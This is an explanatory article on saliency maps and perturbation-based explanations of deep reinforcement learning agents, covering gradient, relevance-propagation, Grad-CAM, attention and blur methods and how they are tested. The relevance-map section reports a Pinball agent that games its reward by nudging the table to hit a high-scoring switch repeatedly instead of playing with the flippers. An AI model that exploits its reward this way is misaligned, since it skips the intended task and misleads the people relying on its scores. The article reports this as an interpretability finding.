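# Saliency maps and perturbation-based explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents

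## Reinforcement learning agents and the idea of scoring their inputs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network holds the learned behaviour in a very large number of numerical weights. Agents of this kind have reached superhuman play in several games, but nobody can read their weights like a list of rules. One response is to ask which parts of the agent's input a single decision depended on. For agents that receive images, the answer is usually a saliency map, a heatmap over the image that is bright where the image mattered to the decision.

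Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorted more than 250 papers by what they set out to explain. The survey counts 176 works on an agent's overall behaviour, 13 on stretches of play and 90 on single actions, including those on saliency maps. Of the 54 works that explain an action by the importance of parts of the input, 32 use saliency maps. Among these, 15 take the map from an attention mechanism (a component of the network that weights regions of the image), 10 alter the image and measure the response, and 7 use gradients. Another 13 of the 54 use SHAP, a family of approximations to the Shapley value, which is a game-theoretic way of dividing credit. A method's popularity is weak evidence of its quality here, because only 55 of the 238 papers squarely within the field compare their method with another explanation method. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic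 Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the use of saliency maps on agents as mainly exploratory so far, and counts two earlier studies that moved towards analysing the maps systematically. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that methods of this type often explain low-level features but not high-level decisions.

### One frame of Pong

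The Atari game Pong has two paddles and a ball. The agent moves the right-hand paddle against a built-in opponent. The reward is +1 when the opponent misses the ball and −1 when the agent does.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop that all such agents share. At time $t$ the agent receives the state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. The environment, here the game, then returns a reward $R_{t+1}$ and the next state $S_{t+1}$. In Pong the state is the screen. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) converted the screen to greyscale and shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, so their agent received 6,400 numbers between 0 and 1. The actions are effectively up, down and stay.

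Most steps in Pong bring no reward at all, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would learn nothing useful. It learns instead to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Greydanus and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a point that comes 100 steps after the next reward counts for $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, of a point.

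The policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the rule that gives a probability for each action $a$ in a state $s$. The value $V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy, and the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the advantage as the difference between the two:

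$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The value is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage therefore measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state.

A network that represents a policy does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one raw score per action, the logit $z_a$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

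$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(z_a)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b)}$$

Suppose the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, slightly above its centre. Invented but plausible numbers for that frame would be:

| Action | Logit | Probability | Q-value | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 2 | 70.5% | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Stay | 1 | 26.0% | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Down | −1 | 3.5% | −0.80 | −1.49 |

The value of this state is 0.69, so the agent will probably win the point, and most of the Q-value of "up" reflects that. The advantages instead show that "up" and "stay" are about equally good, while "down" loses the point.

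Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities (logits of 3, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 4, 3 and 1). A method that measures logits can therefore detect a change even when the agent's behaviour stays the same.

### Actor-critic agents and deep Q-networks

An actor-critic agent produces both a policy (the actor) and a value (the critic). Greydanus and colleagues trained theirs with the A3C algorithm and used one network for both. Each frame passes through four convolutional layers, which respond to local visual patterns, and then through a layer with memory, an LSTM of 256 units. For a game with $n$ actions, the network outputs $n$ logits, which go through the softmax, and one value. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time.

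As Cheng and colleagues describe it, a deep Q-network (DQN) takes in the state and produces a Q-value for every action at once, and the agent plays the action with the highest Q-value. It has no separate policy. In the frame above, the network would produce the Q-value column and the agent would move up. In the dueling network, a variant by Wang and colleagues, the later layers split into two streams, one for the value and one for the advantages, and a final module combines them into Q-values.

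The values and Q-values that these networks produce are estimates and can be wrong. If the critic estimates a position's value at 0.69 but the true expected return is 0.2, a saliency map for the critic shows which parts of the input the mistaken estimate depends on.

### The choices behind every map

Feature attribution scores each feature of an input by its influence on a model's output. A saliency map displays these scores for an image in colour. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and shows that three choices define each method: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the result. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to build more than 60 new methods.

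Scoring an agent's inputs first requires deciding what counts as a feature. In Pong, the features could be pixels, patches of pixels, or objects (the ball and the two paddles). *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA, a method for explaining moves in both board games and Atari games, and uses the 64 squares of the board as the features in chess. A single pixel means little to a human reader. Objects mean more, but someone has to define them beforehand, and anything left out cannot receive a score, even if the network depends on it.

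A network with 6,400 inputs needs 6,400 numbers, so an input cannot be removed without putting another value in its place. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a grey square over part of an image adds its own colours and edges, which may affect the output. In Pong, painting over the ball in the background colour produces an image of an empty court, which the network often receives in the pause after each point. The output then shows how the network responds when there is no ball, rather than when the ball's position is unknown. Greydanus and colleagues instead blur the region, which spreads out the ball's pixels, and they interpret this as making the policy less certain where the ball is. Other methods average the output over many substitute values.

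Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as a pixel changes by a tiny amount, which Covert and colleagues describe as an infinitesimal perturbation. They don't remove any of the input. They measure how sensitive the output is to a slightly brighter or darker ball, which may differ from the effect of removing the ball.

The output to measure can be the policy, the value, a Q-value or the advantage, and Saulières lists methods that use each. The choice strongly affects which regions appear salient, even for one network and one frame. When Greydanus and colleagues followed their agents through training, the most salient regions for the actor were generally very different from those for the critic.

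Finally, the change in output has to be turned into a score. Squaring the difference is common, but it discards the sign, so a region that counted against an action can score as high as one that supported it. A plain difference keeps the sign. The scores also depend on whether features are removed one at a time or in combination. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car at a junction with a road sign. The car turns right if it sees an arrow to the right or a distance of ten miles, and otherwise picks a direction at random. Hiding only the arrow or only the distance leaves the probability of turning right at 1, so a method that removes one feature at a time would score both at zero, although hiding both lowers the probability to 0.5.

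The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could become known, and it splits the credit equally between arrow and distance. But the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of features. Three objects in Pong have 8 subsets, while 6,400 pixels have $2^{6400}$, so any method that considers combinations of pixels has to approximate.

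### Why an agent is harder to explain than an image classifier

These methods are technically easy to carry over from image classifiers to reinforcement learning agents. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a technique that treats a classifier as a black box applies just as readily to an agent's choice of action in one state. It is harder to know what a good explanation would look like. When a classifier labels an image as a robin, anyone can check whether the heatmap covers the bird, but nobody can mark in advance which pixels of a Pong frame should matter to an agent's choice to move up.

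An agent also makes its decisions in sequence, and the same paper notes that their causes can lie in the past or the future. The paddle may move up now to set up a shot several steps away, which a heatmap over the present frame cannot show. Because rewards can be delayed, an ordinary value output adds together points expected soon and points expected much later, and it allows only one saliency map for the whole sum. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) instead has a network estimate the reward at each future step separately. For one frame of Breakout, an Atari game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, it presents saliency maps for the reward expected 1 step ahead, the reward expected 40 steps ahead, and the difference between them.

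A low saliency score is harder to interpret when an agent has memory. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so it gives only a partial view of the state. The Atari agents of Wang and colleagues receive several recent frames stacked together. The agent of Greydanus and colleagues receives one frame at a time and keeps information from earlier frames in its LSTM layer. Their method blurs only the newest frame, so the memory of the earlier, sharp frames stays intact. If the ball then scores low, it may not have mattered to the decision, or the memory may already have supplied its path. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters, and they ran preliminary experiments on it.

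Q-values pose their own problem because each one combines the value of the state with the value of the action. Suppose that hiding the opponent's paddle lowers all three Q-values in the table by 0.5, to 0.3, 0.1 and −1.3. A method that scores features by the drop in the Q-value of "up" would give the paddle a score of 0.5, a large effect. But the Q-value of "up" is still 0.2 higher than that of "stay", so a DQN would make the same move even though the estimated value of the position has fallen.

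Puri and colleagues show the same thing in a chess position where the white queen plays no part in the winning tactic. Removing the queen changes the Q-values of all moves by roughly the same amount, so earlier methods mark it as important to the move. The dueling network separates value and advantage into two streams, and Wang and colleagues drew gradient maps for both in the driving game Enduro. With no car immediately ahead, the value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage map showed little. Once a car was directly in front, the advantage map responded too.

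### The charge against maps without guarantees

Beechey and colleagues place the gradient maps of Wang and colleagues, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and SARFA among methods that lack the theoretical guarantees of Shapley values, meaning proved properties that fix what a score can be. They also write that the lack of explanation hinders the deployment of agents, particularly in safety-critical settings, and ask whether an operator who cannot understand an agent's decisions should entrust it with a nuclear fusion reactor. Cheng and colleagues raise a similar concern about opacity in healthcare, autonomous driving and financial risk assessment. Even if dangerous settings require explanations, the missing guarantees rule out these maps there only if a map with no proved property cannot give an operator the understanding the setting demands. A map may be right even if nothing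 has been proved about it, and an operator might still be unable to act safely on scores that come with a proof about how they divide up an output.

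## Maps from gradients, relevance propagation and attention

The simplest of the maps that Beechey and colleagues criticise comes straight from the network's derivatives. For the two streams of their dueling network, Wang and colleagues compute

$$\left|\nabla_s \hat V(s;\theta)\right| \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\nabla_s \hat A(s,\hat a;\theta)\right|, \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat A(s,a';\theta)$$

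Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and the hats mark its estimates. The symbol $\nabla_s$ denotes the derivatives of one output with respect to every pixel, which together form the Jacobian. If the derivative of the value with respect to a pixel is 0.3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the value by about 0.003. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives, so the maps take little computation. Wang and colleagues draw them in red over the grey frame.

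Mapping the state value separately from the differences between actions keeps the value from obscuring those differences, as it can in a map of a single Q-value. In the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that a trained agent's average state value was about 15, while its best and second-best Q-values differed by about 0.04.

### Why gradient maps look noisy

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, produced gradient maps for several agents playing Breakout and Seaquest. All the maps contained noise mixed with the important features, and the researchers judged the method very poorly suited to debugging.

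To see where such speckle can come from, suppose one unit in the network compares two neighbouring pixels and outputs $\max(0,\ 5x_1 - 5x_2 + 0.1)$. On an empty grey patch the pixels are equal, so the unit outputs 0.1 and its derivatives are 5 and −5. Their absolute values mark both pixels as important, although the patch is empty. If the second pixel is brighter by just 0.03, the output and both derivatives are zero. A real network combines thousands of such units, so the map can change sharply between patches that look the same. Training moves the network's outputs towards their targets but does not directly constrain the derivatives.

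*Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) describes how to use further training to produce a policy whose gradients resemble the maps that blurring produces. The new policy's gradient maps concentrate on the paddle and ball, whereas the original policy's were noisy. But the cleaner maps describe the new policy, not the original. Their resemblance to the blur maps can't count as independent confirmation because the policy was trained to produce it.

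Guided backpropagation instead changes the backward pass, setting negative signals to zero at each ReLU (a unit that outputs $\max(0,x)$). Rosynski and colleagues got their best and most stable maps this way. One of their agents scored over 3,000 points in Seaquest, so its reward gave no sign of a fault, but the map of its value stream was strong and chaotic. This led them to two programming errors in that stream, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the two streams. The map could be useful here without being exactly right, because they could check the code.

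### When the slope is zero

Noise is a matter of degree, but a derivative can also miss an influence completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1-x)$$

Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as an input $x$ increases from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the derivative is 0, so a gradient map assigns $x$ zero importance, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

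The softmax flattens in a similar way. The derivative of an action's probability $\pi$ with respect to its own logit is $\pi(1-\pi)$. In the Pong frame tabulated earlier, "up" has a probability of 70.5%, so the derivative is 0.21. At 99.9% it would be 0.001, so a gradient map of the probability fades as the agent becomes more certain. Taking the gradient of the logit instead avoids this problem, but units inside the network can still saturate.

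Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

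The scores depend heavily on the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and scores zero. If a Ms. Pac-Man agent turns into a corridor because no ghost is there, the corridor's black floor gets no credit. The path also passes through dimmed versions of the screen that never appeared in training.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself, where a gradient describes how the output would change. The network first processes the frame as usual, and the method stores every unit's activation. It then gives the chosen output, say a Q-value of 0.8, a relevance of 0.8, and passes this amount backwards. Each unit splits its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, and the process continues until it reaches the pixels. Under one common rule only positive contributions count:

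$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+}\,R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$, and the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. If a unit has relevance 0.6 and its inputs contributed 2, 1 and −1, those inputs receive relevance 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

*Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Huber, Schiller and André, 2019) extended the method to dueling networks, where an action's Q-value is the state's value plus the action's advantage over the average action. In the Pong frame the average Q-value is 0.2, so the 0.8 for "up" splits into 0.2 for the value stream and 0.6 for the advantage stream. The method propagates each amount back separately.

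The rule fails in a losing position. Suppose the Q-value is −0.6 for "up" and −0.8 and −1.0 for the other two actions. The value stream then contributes −0.8 to the Q-value for "up", and the advantage stream contributes +0.2. The rule assigns relevance only to the positive contribution, so the advantage stream receives the entire −0.6, even though it raised the Q-value.

Huber and colleagues also tried a more selective rule that passes all the relevance in the convolutional layers to the largest contributor. On a frame of Enduro, the ordinary rule highlighted the cars and the edge of the road, while the selective rule highlighted only the nearby cars. In Space Invaders, the selective map left out the obstacles the player can shelter behind. Huber and colleagues suggested that an optimal strategy may not need these obstacles, but they did not test this by removing them. Both rules conserve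 total relevance, so conservation doesn't show which map is right. A rule that always passes relevance to one contributor will produce a focused map even if the network's evidence is spread out.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) makes more convincing use of relevance maps. After their agent had trained for a long time on Atari's Pinball, its maps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers. This prompted Lapuschkin and colleagues to examine the recorded play, which established that the agent was nudging the table so that the ball passed over a switch repeatedly, without using the flippers at all.

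Their maps also needed a special rule at the pixels, because a black pixel has a value of zero and would get no relevance under the ordinary rule. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead distributed relevance among the pixels in proportion to the squared weights, so this last step does not depend on the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

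### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer. Such a layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that each respond to one visual pattern. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, adapted the method to an actor-critic agent. They take the derivative of an action's logit $h^a$ with respect to every cell of feature map $L^k$, and average it over the $Z$ cells:

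$$\alpha_k^a = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial h^a}{\partial L^k_{ij}}$$

They then add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight $\alpha_k^a$, dampen the negative results (the original method sets them to zero), and stretch the grid over the frame. The resulting map is coarse. In a standard DQN, the three convolutional layers reduce an 84 by 84 pixel frame to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers a block of 12 by 12 pixels.

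Averaging the gradients can distort a Grad-CAM heatmap more than its coarse resolution does. In Pong, for example, a feature map might respond wherever the ball is. A ball above the paddle raises the logit for "up" and a ball below lowers it, so the derivatives are positive in the upper cells and negative in the lower ones. They can average to zero, and the ball then disappears from the heatmap even though its position decides the action. Rosynski and colleagues expected Grad-CAM to highlight the particular fish that an agent was fleeing or hunting in Seaquest. They found no such link between the map and the action, and suggested averaging as a possible reason. Their maps were also often inverted, with a bright background and dark objects.

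A saliency map may fail to highlight something the agent depends on. Weitkamp and colleagues had an agent that kept running out of oxygen in Seaquest, and its maps showed no strong response at the oxygen bar. They suggested that the agent may never have connected the bar with dying. Rosynski and colleagues found that Grad-CAM failed to show the bar for their agents, while guided backpropagation showed it in the value stream of one that had also never learned to surface. Weitkamp and colleagues mapped only the actor, so their agent's critic may have depended on the bar too.

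Rosynski and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM mainly for early checks on training. A variant that uses guided gradients produced readable maps of Seaquest after 325 episodes, whereas the rewards showed learning only after about 1,500. Once the agent was fully trained, the variant's maps had no highlights.

### Learned features in CoinRun

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, also worked with an internal layer, but kept its positions and patterns apart. Their agent plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the only reward is for reaching a coin at the end. They applied integrated gradients to the third of its five convolutional layers:

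$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla_a F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

Here $A(x)$ is the layer's output for frame $x$, $F$ is the rest of the network up to the value, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The scores add up to the network's value for $x$ minus $F(0)$, its value when the layer's output is all zeros.

Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the layer's 32 channels to a few features, and named each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most. Their maps show in colour where the network detects coins, buzzsaws or enemies, and whether each detection raises or lowers the value. In one frame, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin.

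They also tested the features by editing the network. They changed the next layer's weights so that it no longer received one feature, and ran each version on 10,000 levels:

| Version | Failed at buzzsaws | Failed at enemies moving left | Failed at enemies moving right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
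| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

This is much stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap, because the edit changed behaviour in the predicted way and left most other abilities alone. But removing the feature caused only about 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must also detect them in other ways. The test is of the features and does not confirm the size or sign of each attribution score. Hilton and colleagues saw some buzzsaws receive positive and negative scores in neighbouring positions, and they suspect that correlated inputs are the cause. If coins and long walls both mark the end of a level, for example, a network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with almost the same result.

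More of the features were interpretable when training was more varied. Two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of features interpretable with 100 training levels, compared with 70% to 96% with 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind, and Hilton and colleagues call the link between diversity and interpretability highly unproven.

### Attention maps

An attention mechanism produces a map as part of the agent's own computation. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built Atari agents that receive the screen only through such a mechanism. Convolutional and memory layers turn the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, each with a key vector $k_{ij}$ and a content vector $c_{ij}$. The agent's memory produces a query vector $q$, and then

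$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(q\cdot k_{i'j'})}, \qquad u = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to one and form an attention map. Each frame has four such maps. The layers that choose the action receive the summary $u$. In Breakout, one of the maps settles on a point in the ball's path, and the agent moves towards the ball once the ball crosses that point.

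An attention weight alone does not measure a cell's influence, because it multiplies a content vector that may be close to zero. A cell with weight 0.9 and content 0.01 adds 0.009 to the summary, while a cell with weight 0.1 and content 5 adds 0.5. Later layers may also discard what a cell adds. A cell does not correspond exactly to a patch of the screen either, since earlier layers have mixed in neighbouring pixels and previous frames.

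Mott and colleagues acknowledge that their attention maps may not be a complete explanation. When they set every attention weight below a tenth of the maximum to zero, scores on four games stayed broadly similar. The agents can therefore do without the content of the dark regions, but showing that every bright region matters would require removing the bright ones. The researchers also pasted a fish into a part of the Seaquest screen where fish never appear. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached it and fired. The fish affected the agent's behaviour, but an agent without an attention mechanism might have reacted the same way.

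### Robot policies in 2026

Researchers now apply the same techniques to vision-language-action models, robot policies that build on networks trained on images and text. These policies take camera images, a written instruction and often readings from the robot's sensors, and output movements. Many learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, but the attribution problem is much the same.

*GRAF-VLA* (2026) combines attention weights with gradients because a large weight may have no effect on the output. It compares methods by how much a policy's action changes when parts of the image change, across the 50 tasks of the Meta-World benchmark. Raw attention did clearly worse when taken from all layers than from the shallow layers alone, so the deeper layers were useful only with gradients. The maps also cover the text and robot-state inputs. In a task with a faucet, the highlighted word was "faucet"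 at the first step and "clockwise" afterwards. The image scores were weak, while one sensor reading, which a heatmap over the camera image alone would have left out, dominated the robot-state scores throughout.

*DynaFLIP* (2026) uses Grad-CAM to compare image encoders, the parts of a policy that process the camera image. The maps for its own encoder highlight task-relevant objects, while those for rival encoders are often more diffuse. However, it computes the maps from the negative squared error between the predicted action and the correct one. The gradient of this score is proportional to the error, so it vanishes when the prediction is perfect. The maps therefore show which regions could change the remaining error, and they can be blank even when the policy depends completely on the image.

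Each of these maps describes a single decision, but a robot's movement changes what its camera records next. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues that earlier analyses do not directly measure when a policy needs each type of input, or how that input's contribution to success carries through later states and actions. It concludes that researchers must alter the actual inputs and track the effects as the robot keeps acting.

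## Blurring parts of the image: the method of Greydanus and colleagues

Greydanus and colleagues alter the actual input, but only one frame at a time, and they do not follow the effects into later frames. They blur a small region of the frame, run the network again and measure how much its outputs change. Repeating this across the frame produces one saliency map for the actor and one for the critic. The method needs no derivatives, so it does not depend on how smooth the network is.

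### From a blurred region to a score

The method starts with a mask $M(i,j)$, an array with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The numbers form a two-dimensional Gaussian, a smooth bump that peaks at the chosen pixel $(i,j)$ and has a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). With a peak of 1, the mask falls to 0.61 at 5 pixels from the center, 0.14 at 10 and 0.01 at 15.

The method also needs a blurred copy of the whole frame, $A(I_t,\sigma_A)$. Each pixel in the copy is a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma_A = 3$. The mask then controls how the original frame $I_t$ and the copy mix:

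$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t + M(i,j)\odot\big(A(I_t,\sigma_A) - I_t\big)$$

The result is the blurred copy where the mask is 1 and the original frame where it is close to 0. The transition is gradual, so the blurred region has no visible border.

Blurring a very small object nearly deletes it, as well as making its position uncertain. Suppose the ball in Pong covers two pixels of brightness 1 on a black court. The blur spreads this brightness so widely that each of the two pixels drops to about 0.03. The network may respond to such a faint smudge much as it would to an empty court.

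The network processes the altered frame together with its unaltered memory of earlier frames. The score for the policy is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac12\left\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to the present, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame blurred, and $\pi_u$ is the list of logits. The double bars mean that the method squares the change in each logit and adds up the results. Suppose blurring one region has these effects:

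| Action | Logit before | Logit after | Squared change | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 72.8% | 48.2% |
| Stay | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 16.3% | 35.7% |
| Down | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10.9% | 16.1% |

The squared changes add up to 0.8, and half of that gives a score of 0.4. If the logits had moved by the same amounts in the opposite direction, to 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the score would also be 0.4, but the probability of "up" would have risen to 88%. A bright region may therefore have made the chosen action either more or less likely.

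The sum also includes every action, and Puri and colleagues object that a region can therefore score highly because it affects an action the agent did not choose. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) found that the maps depend only weakly on the weights of the network's output layer, which they attribute to the same sum. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because probabilities gave less sharp maps. However, if blurring a region shifts all the logits by the same amount, the region gets a positive score even though the agent's behaviour does not change.

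The score for the critic is half the squared change in its single output:

$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac12\left(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\right)^2$$

If blurring a region lowers the value from 0.69 to 0.39, the score is 0.045. This score is not comparable with the 0.4 above, because it is based on expected reward and the 0.4 is based on logits. Greydanus and colleagues draw the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red over the same frame. In their published notebook, they set the brightness by hand, with a factor of 200 for the actor and 100 for the critic. A viewer can compare two blue regions of a frame, but a region that is more blue than red did not necessarily affect the actor more than the critic.

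Scoring all 6,400 pixels of an 80 by 80 frame would require 6,400 passes through the network. Greydanus and colleagues score only every fifth pixel in each direction. This gives a 16 by 16 grid, which requires 256 passes, plus one for the original frame. Each pass provides scores for both maps. They then stretch the grid of scores to the size of the game screen. A video of 2,000 frames still takes about half a million passes, whereas gradient maps take one backward pass per output for each frame.

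The wide masks also limit the detail of the map. When the ball is 5 pixels from the paddle, a mask centered on the ball also blurs the nearest part of the paddle at about 61% of full strength, so the method can barely separate the effects of the ball and the paddle just before they meet.

### Why blur instead of a grey patch

Greydanus and colleagues illustrate the danger of a grey square with an image classifier that becomes more confident that a picture contains an elephant.

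Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had already compared a constant colour, random noise and blur as ways to delete part of a photograph. Their method searches for the smallest deletion that stops a classifier from recognising an object. When the search used a constant colour on a photograph of a maypole, it reduced the classifier's score from 0.96 to zero by adding sharp artefacts to the sky, leaving the pole in place. Constant colours and noise create sharp contrasts, so they produce such artefacts more easily than blur does. Greydanus and colleagues use blur but do not search for a mask. Their mask has the same shape everywhere, so no optimisation pushes it towards artefacts, though one could still arise by chance.

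*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) notes that when a blurred image is the baseline for integrated gradients, pixels similar to their neighbours may receive less importance than pixels that stand out. The method of Greydanus and colleagues has the same bias. Blurring the edge of a hole in Breakout's brick wall changes many pixels, but blurring the middle of a wide, evenly coloured area changes none, so that area scores zero even if the network depends on its colour.

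Greydanus and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for their choice. Write $\delta = M(i,j)\odot(A(I_t,\sigma_A) - I_t)$ for the change that the blur makes to the frame. For a small change, each logit $z_a$ moves by approximately

$$z_a(I_t+\delta) - z_a(I_t) \approx \nabla z_a(I_t)\cdot\delta$$

The right-hand side multiplies the derivative for each pixel by the amount the blur changes that pixel, then adds up the products. This sum is a directional gradient, the slope of the logit in the direction of the blur. An ordinary gradient map allows every pixel to change independently, including in ways that produce images unlike any real frame. Blurring restricts the change to one that a person can recognise, and Greydanus and colleagues hypothesise that this makes their maps easier to interpret. As evidence, they compare their maps visually with gradient maps, but they do not measure which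 are more faithful.

The approximation is poor when the change is large, as it is for a ball that fades from 1 to 0.03. This can be an advantage. In the earlier example of an output that rises to 1 and then stays flat, the slope at $x=2$ is zero, but a blur that lowered $x$ from 2 to 0 would change the output by 1 and give a score of 0.5. Some of the improvement over gradient maps may therefore come from the size of the change rather than its direction.

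Mott and colleagues applied the blur test to their agent with built-in attention. In the example they show, the blur map corresponds well with the agent's attention map and highlights points along the path the agent is about to take. This agreement is encouraging because the two maps are calculated differently. However, the comparison is only visual, and a high attention weight does not prove influence either.

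### A test with a planted cue

Nobody knows which pixels should be bright in an ordinary agent's saliency map, so Greydanus and colleagues built agents for which they had good reason to know. They started with a strong "expert" agent for each of Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. At every frame, they encoded the expert's most probable action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of the image. Each possible action had its own position, and only the position for the expert's action lit up.

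They then used supervised learning, without rewards, to train new agents to predict the expert's action. One group, the "overfit" agents, received correct hints and could succeed by copying them. The control agents received random values in the same pixels, so they had to use the ball, the paddle and the other objects in the game.

When training stopped after 3 million frames, all the agents had average scores at or above human baselines, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But in all three games, the overfit agents' saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels, while the control agents' maps highlighted objects in the game.

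This is the strongest evidence for the method in the 2018 paper. The control agents matter because their frames also contained hint pixels. If the method highlighted any small bright dot, the hints would have stood out for both groups, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned.

The test is also easy. In the 2017 workshop version of the paper, Greydanus and colleagues call the example contrived. The cue is in a fixed place, away from everything else, and contains the complete answer. It is also only a few isolated pixels, the kind of detail that blurring removes best. An agent that combines the positions of several objects would be a harder case.

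Greydanus and colleagues also inferred from how they had trained the overfit agents that these agents used the hints. They don't report testing this directly by lighting up the wrong hint and seeing whether the agent follows it. The agents may not have relied on the hints alone, since their maps also highlighted the ball in some frames.

### The study of 31 students

Greydanus and colleagues next tested whether non-experts could use the maps to detect the overfit agent. They surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University, who watched videos of one overfit and one control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then the same videos with maps. After each pair of videos, the students answered multiple-choice questions, including one about which agent had the more robust strategy. Greydanus (2017), in *visualize atari*, published videos of the two agents with and without maps.

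| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The control agent | 35.5% (11 students) | 58.1% (18) |
| The overfit agent | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

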